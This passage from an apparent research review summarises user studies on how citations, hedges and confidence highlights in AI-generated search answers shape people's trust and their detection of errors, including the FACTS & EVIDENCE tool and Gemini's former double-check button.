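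In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults, text from Google's summaries on topics including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links made people trust the text more and be more willing to share it, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented. This result may differ from Ding and colleagues' because an invented link can look plausible, while a link from someone else's question may be obviously off topic.

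People also vote for answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and choose the better one. The researchers used about 12,000 votes to estimate how each feature of an answer changed its odds of winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim.

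A one-unit difference on the study's scale was associated with 1.33 times the odds of winning for supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and 1.31 times for irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways, so adding irrelevant links to an answer might not win it votes. Still, a developer who trains a model on such votes could end up rewarding the number of citations more than their quality.

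### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

Links can raise people's trust in answers and also help people judge them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, each with an answer from a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

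Another experiment tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group got no help from a model, and the others got answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Everyone could search the web.

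| Mark added to the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Links, no explanation | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% |
| Links, with an explanation | 82.8% → 76.9% | 78.2% → 79.9% |
| First-person hedge | 56.4% → 48.0% | 92.2% → 89.2% |
| Impersonal hedge | 67.2% → 52.0% | 94.8% → 83.1% |

Links improved both figures. In answers without explanations, they raised the share of questions people got right from 44.5% to 52.6%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Some people rejected answers that conflicted with the linked pages, and others rejected answers that came without links. The links were all real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate even when the model's answer was wrong. Links of the quality found in many deployed systems might help less.

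Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. The exception was wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, which did not become more convincing. One such explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations that put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

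Hedges led people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the first-person hedge is worth adding when more than 26% of hedged answers are wrong, since 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.26. The threshold for the impersonal hedge is 43%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a system that is usually right shouldn't hedge at random.

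Overall, people answered 63.9% of the medical questions correctly when the search engine never hedged and 72.8% when it used first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy less, to 67.9%, and that gain could be due to chance. The group without a model did best, at 74.2%, probably because half of the model's answers were wrong and nearly everyone in that group searched the web.

How much people rely on an answer also depends on how strongly it is hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". A developer who wants to convey moderate doubt could easily choose a phrase that makes people dismiss the answer.

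### What readers infer from the wording

A model's confidence can be a much better guide to whether its answer is right than its readers' estimates are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three models were correct, based only on the wording. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. For people who read the ordinary answers, the AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

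The researchers then showed other participants answers with weak, medium or strong expressions of confidence, and afterwards selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This selection only simulates a well-hedged system, since no participant used one.

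Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. Across these experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they replaced. A hedge can alert readers to a possible error, but they still need a way to find the right answer, such as a source.

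### Highlighting doubtful text

Highlighting information by the model's confidence can help readers a great deal when the model makes a serious mistake. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment in which the model gave unreliable information on one difficult task. Only 26% of people made the right choice on that task without highlights, compared with 53% when the system marked low-confidence information and 58% when it marked high-confidence information too. Accuracy on two routine tasks was high with or without highlights, so the highlights didn't seem to put people off correct information. Judging by the reported statistics, each group had only about 40 people.

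More detailed displays may not help more than simple ones. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents, using a model's summaries that contained deliberate errors. Participants could also open the documents.

| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
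| One colour for suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlight worked better than no highlights, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. People tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, and the display with explanations ranked highest. The experiment can't rule out a benefit from explanations, but it shows why a developer shouldn't choose a display based on preference ratings alone.

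Marking individual words looks less promising. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested word-level highlights, a permanent warning to check the answer, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. Each method made people accept fewer wrong answers in at least some settings, but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the model. Some people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting its advice.

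Word-level highlights are also easy to misread. A word can have a low probability because the same fact could be worded differently, but a reader is likely to take the highlight as doubt about the fact. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), word-level marks made people agree with the model more often without helping them detect errors. Marks on relations, a more structured display, led people to click fewer links and search the web less. The experimenters suggest that people may rely on the display instead of checking elsewhere.

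### Two displays that colour sentences

The tool that Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) present in *FACTS & EVIDENCE* lets readers inspect each claim. A user pastes in a text, and the tool splits it into claims, searches the web for evidence and colours each sentence. Next to the text, it lists the evidence for each claim with a verdict and a short reason. Readers can exclude a source or a whole category, such as blogs, and the scores change accordingly. The score of a sentence is

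credibility = pieces of evidence that support its claims ÷ all pieces of evidence

The tool colors a sentence red if its score is below 0.3, orange if it is from 0.3 to below 0.6, and green if it is 0.6 or more. Suppose a sentence gives the title of George Harrison's first solo album, its release date and one place where he recorded it, Bombay, and the tool finds three web pages for each claim. If all the pages on the title and date support those claims but none of the pages on Bombay do, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The sentence is green even though the evidence list shows no support for one of its three claims. If the Bombay claim had its own sentence, that sentence would be red, whether the pages contradicted it or didn't mention it.

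Boonsanong and colleagues tested how well the tool detects errors in about 1,000 model-written responses, but not whether it helps readers. Its F1 scores were 0.84 and 0.87 on text from two models. In a sample of 30 mistakes, about half came from failures to find the right evidence.

Google offered a simpler display in its Gemini chatbot. A button under each answer searched the web and coloured the answer's statements. An October 2024 copy of Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explains the colours:

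| Colour | What Google Search found |
|---|---|
| Green | Content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Content that was probably different, or nothing relevant |
| None | Too little information to evaluate the statement, or no factual statement to check |

Orange therefore had the same ambiguity as red in the other tool. Green came with a link, but Google warned that Gemini hadn't necessarily used that page to write the answer, so the citation could be correct without being faithful.

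The feature seems to be gone. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* still recommended the button in March 2025. A year later, Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* told users to double-check answers but didn't mention a tool for doing so. By 23 October 2026, the help page that had explained the colours was called *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and described only a button that lists sources. These pages don't give a reason for the change.

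Colouring text by confidence may also have reduced trust in sound answers. Li and Aral tested orange highlights for low confidence and a combination of green and orange. Highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the text, even when it indicated high confidence. The experiment didn't test whether people could tell true statements from false ones, so it can't show whether their lower trust was a sensible reaction to unreliable text.

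### Whether unflagged text seems verified

One objection to flags is that readers may assume any statement without a flag has been checked. In Google's display, the search could have failed to settle a statement that has no colour. A reader looking for orange could easily assume it was reliable.

The hedging experiment gives some evidence against this worry, since hedging some answers didn't seem to make errors in the others more convincing. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67.0% of wrong answers. Among people who saw hedges on other questions, those who saw first-person hedges accepted 56.4% of unhedged wrong answers, and those who saw impersonal hedges accepted 67.2%. But one participant reported assuming that the model was usually right when it seemed confident. The comparison also involves separate answers, and people may react differently when only some sentences on a page are flagged.

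Kamei and colleagues tested flags within a text, but their detector caught all 104 sentences with deliberate errors. Unflagged sentences had none of these errors, so trusting them did no harm. In a separate exploratory test, the researchers reversed the labels, and people scored lower on the quiz. This suggests that wrong flags can mislead readers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a missing flag.

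Marks that indicate support can also give false assurance. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested a display of how much source material backs a text. Ratings of true and invented text differed by 1.82 standard deviations among people who saw the display, while people without it couldn't reliably tell the two apart. However, a common misconception can have many sources behind it, so the display can show strong support for a false claim. *HoT* (2025) highlights facts from the user's question that support an answer. A second model gave high confidence to 79% of the highlights in correct answers, but also to 73% of those in wrong ones.

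A developer could label unchecked text "not checked" instead of leaving it unmarked. This would remove the ambiguity but add many more marks to the page. None of these experiments compares the two designs, so it isn't clear whether the label would help readers judge unchecked claims better.

### Whether people stop noticing flags

The other objection is that people may learn to ignore flags if they see too many. The closest evidence concerns citations. Ding and colleagues expected people to check fewer citations as the experiment went on, but found no clear change over ten questions. Participants took a median of 17 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after months of daily use. Unlike flags, citations also don't interrupt readers with false alarms.

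Frequent hedging can also make people less willing to use a system. When the medical search engine used first-person hedges on half of its answers, people's willingness to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness. People who stop using a system don't benefit from its flags, although avoiding a system that is wrong half of the time may be a good decision.

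The usual remedy is to make flags rarer and more accurate. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, 104 of the 123 flagged sentences contained an error, so a reader who checked a flag usually found one. If 5% of citations were unsupported, a reader using the stricter setting of Goo and colleagues' guard would have to check at least nine flags on average to find one unsupported citation, and might reasonably stop checking. The benefits that Kamei and colleagues measured may not carry over to a system with so many false flags.

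Google's button avoided unwanted flags by showing flags only on request. That helps readers who already suspect a problem, but people so rarely open sources that many would probably never press the button. A developer could instead show flags automatically only where an error would do serious harm, such as on a drug dose, and show the rest on request. It is unclear whether readers would keep paying attention to the automatic flags, because none of these experiments followed the same readers for weeks while varying how often the flags were wrong.
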